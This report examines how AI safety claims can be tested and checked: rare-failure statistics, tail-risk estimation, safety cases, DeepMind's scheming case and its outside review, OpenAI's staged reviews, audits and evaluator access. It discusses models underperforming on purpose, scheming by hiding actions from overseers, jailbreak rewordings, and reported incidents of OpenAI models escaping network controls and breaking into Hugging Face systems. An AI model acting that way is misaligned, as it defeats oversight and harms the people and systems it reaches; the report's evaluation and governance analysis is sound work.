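| Distributional validity | Test requests that represent real ones | The same limit for real use |
| Structural generalisation | Safe behaviour that carries over to new wordings and attacks | Evidence that the model avoids the harm itself, not just the tested phrases |

To check the first condition, Kaur looked at the size of eight widely used test sets, which have 250 to 2,100 prompts each. If a model fails on 1 prompt in 100, a test with 299 independent prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. If the model fails on 1 in 1,000, getting below the same 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the sets contains. At that failure rate, AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would find no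 failures 59% of the time.

Comparing two models takes even more data. If one model fails on 1% of requests and another on 0.5%, having the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,700 prompts per model, more than any of the eight sets contains.

For the second condition, Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They therefore don't represent ordinary use, but their designers meant them to represent attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

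For the third condition, Kaur cites published attacks rather than running a new experiment. These attacks succeed by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or framing it as role-play. If they work on a model, it has learned to refuse certain phrases rather than to avoid the harm.

The paper then sets out how many independent trials, all without a failure, each claim needs. Some claims rest on comparing a model that has the stated failure rate with one that fails half as often. If the stated rate is 1 in 100, the worse model would get through 520 prompts without a failure 0.5% of the time and the better one 7.4% of the time, so a test with no failures is good evidence for the better model. At 1 in 1,000, the figures are 59% and 77%, so the same result barely distinguishes the two models.

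| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result favours the safer model by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model this bad would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result favours the safer model by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The result favours the safer model by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

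A verifiable requirement sets the highest acceptable rate, which determines the column. The row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator that starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the last row.

Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical maximum, which is too few for any entry in the right-hand column. That limit seems too low for automated tests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated more than 3 million answers from each of five models. But those answers came from only 313 questions, so they provide much less evidence than 3 million independent trials would. For the rarest harms, testing is limited by the supply of different realistic requests rather than by computing power.

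### Attackers don't ask at random

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for requests drawn the same way as the test requests. Suppose one ordinary request in a million uses a wording that gets past a model's safeguards. Ten million ordinary requests would then produce about ten failures. An attacker who searches for that wording and finds it can use it every time and post it online for others. The failure rate among attackers could then approach 100%, even though the model hasn't changed and the estimate for ordinary requests was correct.

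An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer just by asking the same question many times. Angell and colleagues put their 313 harmful questions to five fairly small open-weight models without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

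Another model graded these answers, and small grading errors matter when there are so many attempts. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise a false alarm on 63% of questions. The much lower figure for Olmo under the same grader suggests that grading errors don't explain most of the increase for Llama. Still, anyone measuring very rare failures needs to check the flagged answers.

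Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and treat the result of a search as a rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a red team that finds a failure has shown that it is possible, but not how often it happens. The failure may be so rare that no ordinary user would ever see it.

Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, since 100 messages are not independent trials when an expert adapts each one to the last answer. But one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. Getting evidence that strong from random prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeds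 against 85% of acceptable models, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a test is informative.

A requirement about attackers could specify their effort, for example that ten independent teams each spend 100 hours attacking the safeguards and none gets through. Even then, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, the next equally skilled team could still have up to a 26% chance of success.

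### Estimating the tail from near-failures

Engineers can sometimes estimate how often a failure will happen without observing one. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung and colleagues, who measured how close cars came to colliding in ordinary driving and fitted a statistical distribution to the closest calls. This method needed much less driving than counting actual collisions, and its predicted collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics. However, the predictions depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

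For a language model, a near-failure can be a request that usually gets a safe answer but has a small chance of a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance for each request in a test set and used the ten highest values to predict the worst case in a larger set. They relied on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In their method, the logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. With invented numbers:

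| Number of requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10^−6) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 (10^−2.67) | Predicted |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 (10^−1.78) | Predicted |

Here the exponent shrinks by a third at each step. A developer that tested only 1,000 requests would probably see no harmful answers, but could predict that some requests in a larger deployment would regularly produce them.

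Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Most of the misuse experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, and the models were versions of Claude from 2024. The largest deployments in the study were about 1,000 times the size of the test, while real ones can be millions of times larger.

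Importance sampling can estimate the very small chance that a model will answer a particular request harmfully. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate chances of about that size from 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling. But even innocent rewording of a request could change the chance by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the chance for another.

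Yang and colleagues went much further, to events as rare as 1 in a billion. For the rarest events in the group that was easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true chance. The other model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, so both were tiny by current standards. Like Angell and colleagues, they needed access to the model's internals. Both methods can also underestimate the chance of failure if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original can produce.

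An outside evaluator without that access could use the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones, and repeats. If one in ten prompts passes each of six levels, the probability that a random prompt passes all six is one in a million. The probabilities multiply as in an event tree, but here the steps are levels of severity.

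Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations per model, and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models. For the two commercial models, the only failure they measured was excessively long answers. Length has a natural scale, so it is easy to tell which prompts bring a model closer to failure. But an agent either deletes a customer's database or doesn't, so an evaluator would have to invent a measure of how close it came. The prompts are also artificial, and Eshra and colleagues caution against treating the probabilities as failure rates in real use.

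All these methods rely on severe failures having something in common with milder or less likely ones. If a model misbehaved only after a certain date, or only when it was sure it wasn't being tested, there might be no near-failures to extrapolate from. Tail estimates are therefore much better evidence about accidents than about deliberate deception.

### Ruling out the ability

A capability ceiling requires that a model lack a given ability, so evaluators don't have to prove a low failure rate. They look for a single success instead, and if they find one that others can reproduce, the model doesn't meet the requirement.

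If testers fail to bring out an ability, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely their search was to find it. To measure this, Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability, tested with the same procedure. Suppose testers bring out the ability in 18 of 20 campaigns on the control. If the new model had the ability too, one campaign would miss it about 10% of the time. One unsuccessful campaign would then lower the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9%, and a second independent one would lower it to about 1%. Random prompts would take far longer to provide evidence this strong. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their testers succeed on them.

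The calculation fails if the ability is harder to bring out in the new model than in the control, or if the new model hides it.

Recent evidence for this approach is mixed. In 2025, several companies could no longer rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, so they added safeguards instead. Outsiders often can't check the claims that remain. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold behind a claim such as "no uplift above threshold". It proposes that if researchers can't share the evidence even confidentially, a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, may mention the result but not use it to justify a release.

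### Limiting exposure

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, so a developer that can't prove a lower rate can instead reduce expected failures by allowing fewer uses. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, 100 uses would have slightly less than a 10% chance of producing a failure.

A developer could then release the model in stages and count each clean stage as further evidence. But keeping the chance of a failure in each stage below 10% would limit each stage to about one thirtieth of the number of clean trials so far, so getting from 3,000 trials to 10 million would take almost 250 stages. In practice, a staged release is more useful for catching fairly common failures before they reach everyone.

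The developer can also limit the damage from each use. For example, the airline's booking assistant has a €200 refund limit. But 10,000 mistakes could still cost €2 million, so the airline would also need a daily limit on total refunds.

Limiting exposure works only if somebody notices failures quickly and can withdraw the model, so it doesn't work for models with published weights. The early users must also resemble the later ones, because an absence of failures among vetted security professionals is weak evidence about use by the general public. Failures may also cluster in time, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. For example, a malicious instruction on a popular website could make thousands of agents fail on the same day.

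There is little direct evidence on how well exposure limits work for rare AI failures. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest chance of a harmful answer in real traffic and using it to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. They didn't test this, but they expect forecasts from live data to be less vulnerable to changes in how people use the model. Such monitoring could help with harms that start small or are reversible. With a biological weapon, the first failure could be catastrophic, so the developer would have to limit in advance who can get the dangerous help.

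## How do separate results add up to a decision to release?

Even if a model meets every requirement on a developer's list, with good evidence for each, the developer still needs a reason to believe that meeting the whole list means the model is safe enough to release. The list may leave out a risk, and several results may depend on the same mistaken assumption. Requirements can also interfere with one another.

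Evaluators can easily miss interference if they test each requirement separately. Suppose reviewers suspend dangerous accounts within an hour when they get 50 alerts a day. The developer then makes its filter more sensitive, which raises the number of alerts to 500 a day. The new filter passes its test, and the reviewers passed theirs last month, but with this many alerts the reviewers can no longer suspend dangerous accounts within an hour.

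### Ten claims at 95%

Doubts add up even when the list is complete and nothing interferes. Suppose a release is safe only if ten claims are all true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The developer can therefore be only about 60% sure that the release is safe. If the claims aren't independent, the answer depends on how the doubts overlap:

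| How the ten claims are related | Chance that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| No two can be false together | 50% |
| Independent | About 60% |
| All true together or all false together | 95% |

Each of the ten results has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is between 5%, if the errors always occur together, and 50%, if no two ever do. Joint confidence is therefore between 50% and 95%, whether or not the errors are related.

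To be at least 95% sure that all ten claims are true without knowing how they are related, the developer needs 99.5% confidence in each. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 5,300 independent trials without a failure, instead of the 3,000 needed for 95% confidence. The extra trials are fairly easy to run when a developer can test a claim with more conversations, but few claims about people or organisations can be tested that way.

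Even in the table's best case, all ten figures can be too high if they rest on the same assumption. Suppose the developer is 99.5% sure of each claim, provided that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, and one of the claims would then be false, confidence that all ten are true falls from 95% to 76%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it above 80%, so the developer would do better to investigate the assumption.

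Combined confidence is higher when only one of several claims has to be true. If two safeguards could each stop an attack, and the developer is 80% sure of each, it can be 96% sure that at least one works, provided they fail independently. If they don't, the figure could be as low as 80%.

### Weighing one risk against another

The developer also has to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that companies' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often include no method for combining them. Other industries sometimes add up weighted scores, or accept a new risk if they have reduced another by at least as much. A railway, for example, might accept slightly more danger at one crossing if new signals prevented more injuries elsewhere on the line.

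The railway can do this because it measures both risks in injuries. An AI developer would have to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against unfair treatment of job applicants or a loss of privacy. With weighted scores, a large improvement in privacy could offset a small increase in pandemic risk, and whoever chose the weights would in effect decide whether to release the model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For the most severe harms, it probably should. A rule that each such risk must stay below its own limit doesn't require weighing risks against each other, and two checkers could apply it in the same way. The developer also needs a limit on the total risk, because ten risks that each stayed just below one disaster in 1,000 years could together cause almost one in 100 years.

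### The parts of a safety case

A safety case sets out in writing how the results support the decision. Its argument must be defensible and apply to a particular setting, according to the definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers have long used safety cases in industries such as rail and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. A company that follows the EU's Code could use a safety case to provide the written justification the Code requires.

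*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model can't break into a company network". Evidence is test results or other facts that people can trust. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Writers start with a top claim about the whole system and divide it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. A verifiable requirement can be one of these sub-claims.

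A newer method, Assurance 2.0, adds recorded doubts called defeaters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that writers must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also adds side claims, which justify a step in the argument. If a writer divides "the model is safe for staff to use" into claims about three risks, the side claim is that no other risk matters. A plain list of requirements doesn't include that claim, so nobody has to defend it.

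The top claim should also specify the kind of release, because the same results might support releasing a model to 50 vetted laboratories but not to the general public.

Some arguments compare the system with what it replaces rather than with a fixed limit. Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system for evaluating tenders. One might defend it by arguing that it is no worse than the officials who previously did the work. But nobody formally certified those officials, so the comparison would show only that the system doesn't make things worse.

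### Missing ability or sufficient safeguards?

A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, which is called an inability argument, or that its safeguards keep people from using the ability. Here is a small example of each, for an imaginary model M and attacks that shut down a whole company:

| Part | Inability argument | Safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Public release of M will not noticeably increase these attacks | Public release of M will not noticeably increase these attacks |
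| Argument | M can't carry out a step that every such attack needs | M can carry out the step, but attackers can't get enough help from it |
| Sub-claim 1 | Every such attack requires spreading from one computer to others | Filters stop at least 99% of attempts to get help |
| Evidence | Records of past attacks and a search by experts for other routes | Results from ten independent teams of testers |
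| Sub-claim 2 | A model that fails on the test networks would also fail on real ones | Staff suspend attackers' accounts within an hour in 95% of cases |
| Evidence | A comparison of the test networks with real ones | Planted conversations and time-stamped records |
| Sub-claim 3 | Testers brought out M's full ability | Nobody can run M without the safeguards |
| Evidence | The elicitation record, and results for a model known to have the ability | Attempts by security experts to steal M's weights |
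| Recorded doubt | M may have failed on purpose | Attackers may split the work into requests that look harmless |

An inability argument relies on a capability ceiling, so a single reproducible success above that ceiling disproves it. A safeguards argument can hold despite occasional failures, but all its sub-claims must stay true for as long as the model is in use. Inability arguments become harder to sustain as models improve, so a developer that relies on one should prepare a safeguards argument before it needs one.

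The developer can use the recorded doubts to choose further tests. For example, to check whether M failed on purpose, it could train a copy of M on similar tasks and reward success. A sudden jump in the score would suggest that M had been hiding the ability, or at least that testers had not brought it out, and sub-claim 3 would fail. If the score barely changed, a smaller doubt would remain, and the developer would have to estimate its size and explain why it was acceptable.

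Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice. The company's safety case could then describe a system that no longer exists.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. The case has two premises:

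1. To cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is skill at hiding its actions from the people overseeing it, and situational awareness is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The second premise is easier to support than a claim that the model lacks both abilities, because one missing ability is enough. But if the model had deliberately done badly in both sets of tests, both lines of evidence would be unreliable.

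*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by six outside reviewers from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

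The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, checked each step of the argument and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

The reviewers found the top claim too vague to check. Google DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether use inside the company meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or meant it only as research.

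The reviewers cited two accidents as evidence against the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both accidents resulted from a bad change to a powerful system and a failure of the usual checks, without any stealth.

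Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and a saboteur would need some stealth to make a deliberate fault look like an accident. But getting one bad change past a routine check may take much less stealth than the most skilled humans have. The examples therefore show that the premise needs much better support, although they don't show that scheming needs no stealth. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had supported the premise mainly with an analogy to human employees, whom ordinary oversight usually stops from doing severe harm.

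On the second premise, they judged that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model does badly on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that the model lacks these abilities in actual use.

The three counter-cases challenge different parts of the argument:

| What the safety case relies on | The reviewers' objection |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model | Nobody ruled out deliberate underperformance, the tests of situational awareness are narrow, and the model may have other tools and more memory in use |
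| Human oversight | AI works faster than employees and produces more than people can check, many copies can make the same mistake, and tired reviewers may come to trust it too much |
| Evidence about the product alone | Tests show how the model behaved at one time, but not whether the company will keep it safe |

The third objection would apply to almost any AI safety case based only on tests. The reviewers point out that the aviation, car, nuclear power and medical device industries all require evidence about the company and its working methods as well as the product. One reason is that a test result can go out of date. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are trying to increase one of the abilities that, according to the safety case, the model lacks. The reviewers want a safety case to list the observations that would invalidate it.

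They also describe how staff could come to rely on a model so heavily that they let other protections weaken. A later model could then exploit those weaknesses. Testing the current model wouldn't reveal this, but records of whether staff still checked its work might. Other useful evidence would show that the company repeats its tests after major changes, or that someone outside the product team can stop a release.

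The review also has limits. The reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop, and some of their objections are about whether the case follows its rules. The gap in the first premise is more serious because it would weaken the conclusion whatever format Google DeepMind had used. The reviewers also praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and some of its own doubts. Most developers' public justifications contain much less for a reviewer to assess.

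### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and explain away the rest. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol plane supports this criticism. In 2006 the plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They therefore missed their best chance to find the design flaws behind the fire.

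AI companies have a similar temptation when a launch date is close. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams of a safety argument to document decisions they have already made. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds a criticism from Leveson's work, that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. The risks of frontier AI have all three problems, and a polished document could make people feel safer than they are.

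One option is to require a counter-case, assigning someone to try to prove the developer wrong. Barrett and colleagues say they took Leveson's approach and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. For some parts of the review, they recommend that each person make an assessment before seeing anyone else's, including the developer's. This reduces the chance that one confident colleague or a well-written safety case will shape everyone's view.

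Independent review can also help, but reviewers need time, access and a willingness to reject the case. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, whom the inquiry criticised for approving the work without proper scrutiny. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for a single round of review, which did not include time for the developer to respond and the reviewers to look again. A company that wants to release a model within weeks would have to involve reviewers much earlier.

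Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one to outside experts. They assess three assumptions about an existing model:

| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every important path to harm | Experts may be able to justify this, but it is difficult for attackers with the resources of a state | Much harder to justify, because the model may find paths that people miss |
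| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task | Justifiable if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's full ability | Justifiable if evaluators have better access to the model than attackers | No clear way to justify it, because the model may underperform on purpose |

They list seven more assumptions for tests meant to warn about future models. One is that a milder ability will appear far enough ahead of the dangerous one to give warning. Suppose a developer repeats its tests each time the computing used in training doubles. If the dangerous ability appears after only 1.5 times as much computing as the milder one, both could appear between two tests, and the developer would get no warning.

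A fixed list of assumptions helps counter confirmation bias because the developer can't leave out the awkward ones. It would also help outsiders spot an assumption shared by many results, as in the example of the ten claims. But experts could still disagree about whether a justification is good enough. Barnett and Thiergart say that development of high-risk systems should not continue unless the assumptions hold with "very high probability", but they don't give a number.

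Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions about models acting on their own, so the rule would halt work on any model for which that risk was serious. They would accept this outcome. A developer could object that the rule would also stop safe models because nobody can prove they are safe. Even without an automatic halt, publishing the assumptions would help people deciding on a release see which doubts they were accepting.

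### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI plans to extend safety cases to the period before a model is ready for release. In July 2026, during an internal hacking test, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a review held only before public release would not have covered it.

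OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that it should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

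To counter confirmation bias, OpenAI's guidelines require a dissent report from someone on another team, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That person looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate view of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders responsible for research and safety, and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run.

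Individual vetoes are useful only if the reviewers think independently. If three people each had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and worked separately, at least one would catch it about 88% of the time. If all three relied on the same summary, the figure could be as low as 50%. The dissent report gives the reviewers a second account of the risk, but its author is still an employee. The guidelines also make safety part of how OpenAI judges the leaders' performance, which could encourage them to take objections seriously or to prefer documents with few objections.

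### From research to staff use to release

On 18 November the company described its later reviews in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model has to pass a safety review before staff can use it for ordinary work, and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed summary:

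| Step | Evidence and safeguards | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and how easily monitors can catch it if it doesn't, including replays of past coding sessions; filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | The model can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems |
| From staff use to release | More safety tests, automated attacks on frontier models, a review of alerts raised during staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models | Far more people can use the model, including some who mean harm |

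OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a major change in risk, since the model leaves its isolated environment. Staff use also produces evidence that laboratory tests can't, because employees give the model real work. But employees aren't typical customers, and few are likely to attack their own company's safeguards, so a period of staff use without incidents is weak evidence about misuse by the public.

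Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group may check the decision at each stage, which is weaker than a commitment to do so. The framework also requires that risks be "sufficiently" minimised before release, a standard that two competent checkers could easily interpret differently.

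Some of the new measures are much easier to verify. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and an assessor could test that with a drill. But the drill would support only one of the claims needed to show that staff can stop a dangerous model in time, because the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to give the order. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours.

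### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has published its guidelines, a description of the stages and reports on some incidents. It also publishes test results for frontier models in system cards. Outsiders can therefore check whether a system card exists and compare the tests in it with those OpenAI promised.

The reasoning behind a particular decision is harder to examine. As Bu describes the guidelines, internal oversight bodies can see the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. The public is promised the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but not the safety cases or the dissent reports. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the training team's reply to an objection addressed it.

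OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside organisations to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For judging a safety case, the most useful access would be to the dissent report, the team's reply and the disputed test records.

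## Who checks the evidence, and when must it be checked again?

A safety case that only the developer has seen is a form of self-declaration. Many ordinary products are sold on the same basis. The maker of a kettle sold in the EU tests it, signs a declaration that it meets the law and attaches the CE mark, without asking anyone's permission. This works well enough because authorities can buy the kettle, test it and order it off the market, and because a faulty kettle harms few people.

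For riskier products such as pacemakers, EU law requires a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products of that kind. For new car models in the EU, as for airliners, a public authority must approve the design before anyone can sell it. AI models have looser versions of all three checks:

| Who checks | Other products | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
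| The maker | Signs a legal declaration and keeps a file that authorities can demand | Publishes test results or a framework, and in the EU sends a report to the AI Office |
| An outside body | Needs official approval and can lose it | Needs no approval, and the developer usually decides what it can see |
| The government | Approves the product before sale | Tests some models, mostly by agreement with the developer |

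Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but it can't compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among the gaps in the country's approach, along with the lack of independent verification and of safety evidence before release. Illinois goes further on audits with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). But the law relies on frameworks that companies write themselves, so a vague framework would leave the auditor little to check.

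Official approval of an inspector doesn't guarantee a good check. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, an officially approved inspector (a "notified body"), was certifying its quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited eight times, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or the implants.

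### What can an audit rule out?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

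AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further but aren't yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4.

For the requirement that staff suspend dangerous accounts within an hour in 95% of planted cases, an AAL-1 auditor might have only the company's summary of its own drill. An AAL-2 auditor could read the time-stamped records, interview the reviewers and perhaps plant some cases. A company determined to cheat could still alter the records or warn its staff, as PIP could before each visit. Any report of "requirement met" should therefore include the AAL.

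The paper also proposes accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that inspects US accounting firms. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work if audits became standard. That is a reason to have someone else set the accreditation rules, but it doesn't weaken the case for stating how much an audit relied on claims by the company that the auditor didn't verify.

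### How much access does each requirement need?

The EU's Code calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. The time can be very short; Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

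The paper defines three levels of access for evaluators. At AL1, they get minimal information about the model and black-box access, meaning they can send requests and read the answers. AL2 provides substantial information and adds grey-box access, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. AL3 provides comprehensive information and white-box access, so evaluators can study the model's internal activity and train it further. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability and AL3 for the largest jumps.

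What evaluators can verify depends on the level:

| Requirement (numbers are illustrative) | Least access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of requests on a jailbreak list get usable help | AL1 | Evaluators only have to send the requests and grade the answers |
| The chance of one particular dangerous answer is below 1 in a million | AL2 | The probabilities give the figure directly, while sampling would take about 3 million clean attempts |
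| The model can't do a task even after further training | AL3 | Evaluators have to train a copy |
| Staff suspend dangerous accounts within an hour | None of the three | The evidence is in the company's records and drills |

The last row shows why the two scales are not interchangeable. An evaluator could have complete access to a model's weights without learning who reads the alerts at weekends.

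Matching access to the size of the update is also circular. If a developer believes an update is minor, evaluators get AL1 access, the level least likely to reveal that the developer is wrong. Occasional AL3 reviews of randomly chosen, apparently minor updates would show how often developers are wrong.

### Evaluators inside the company

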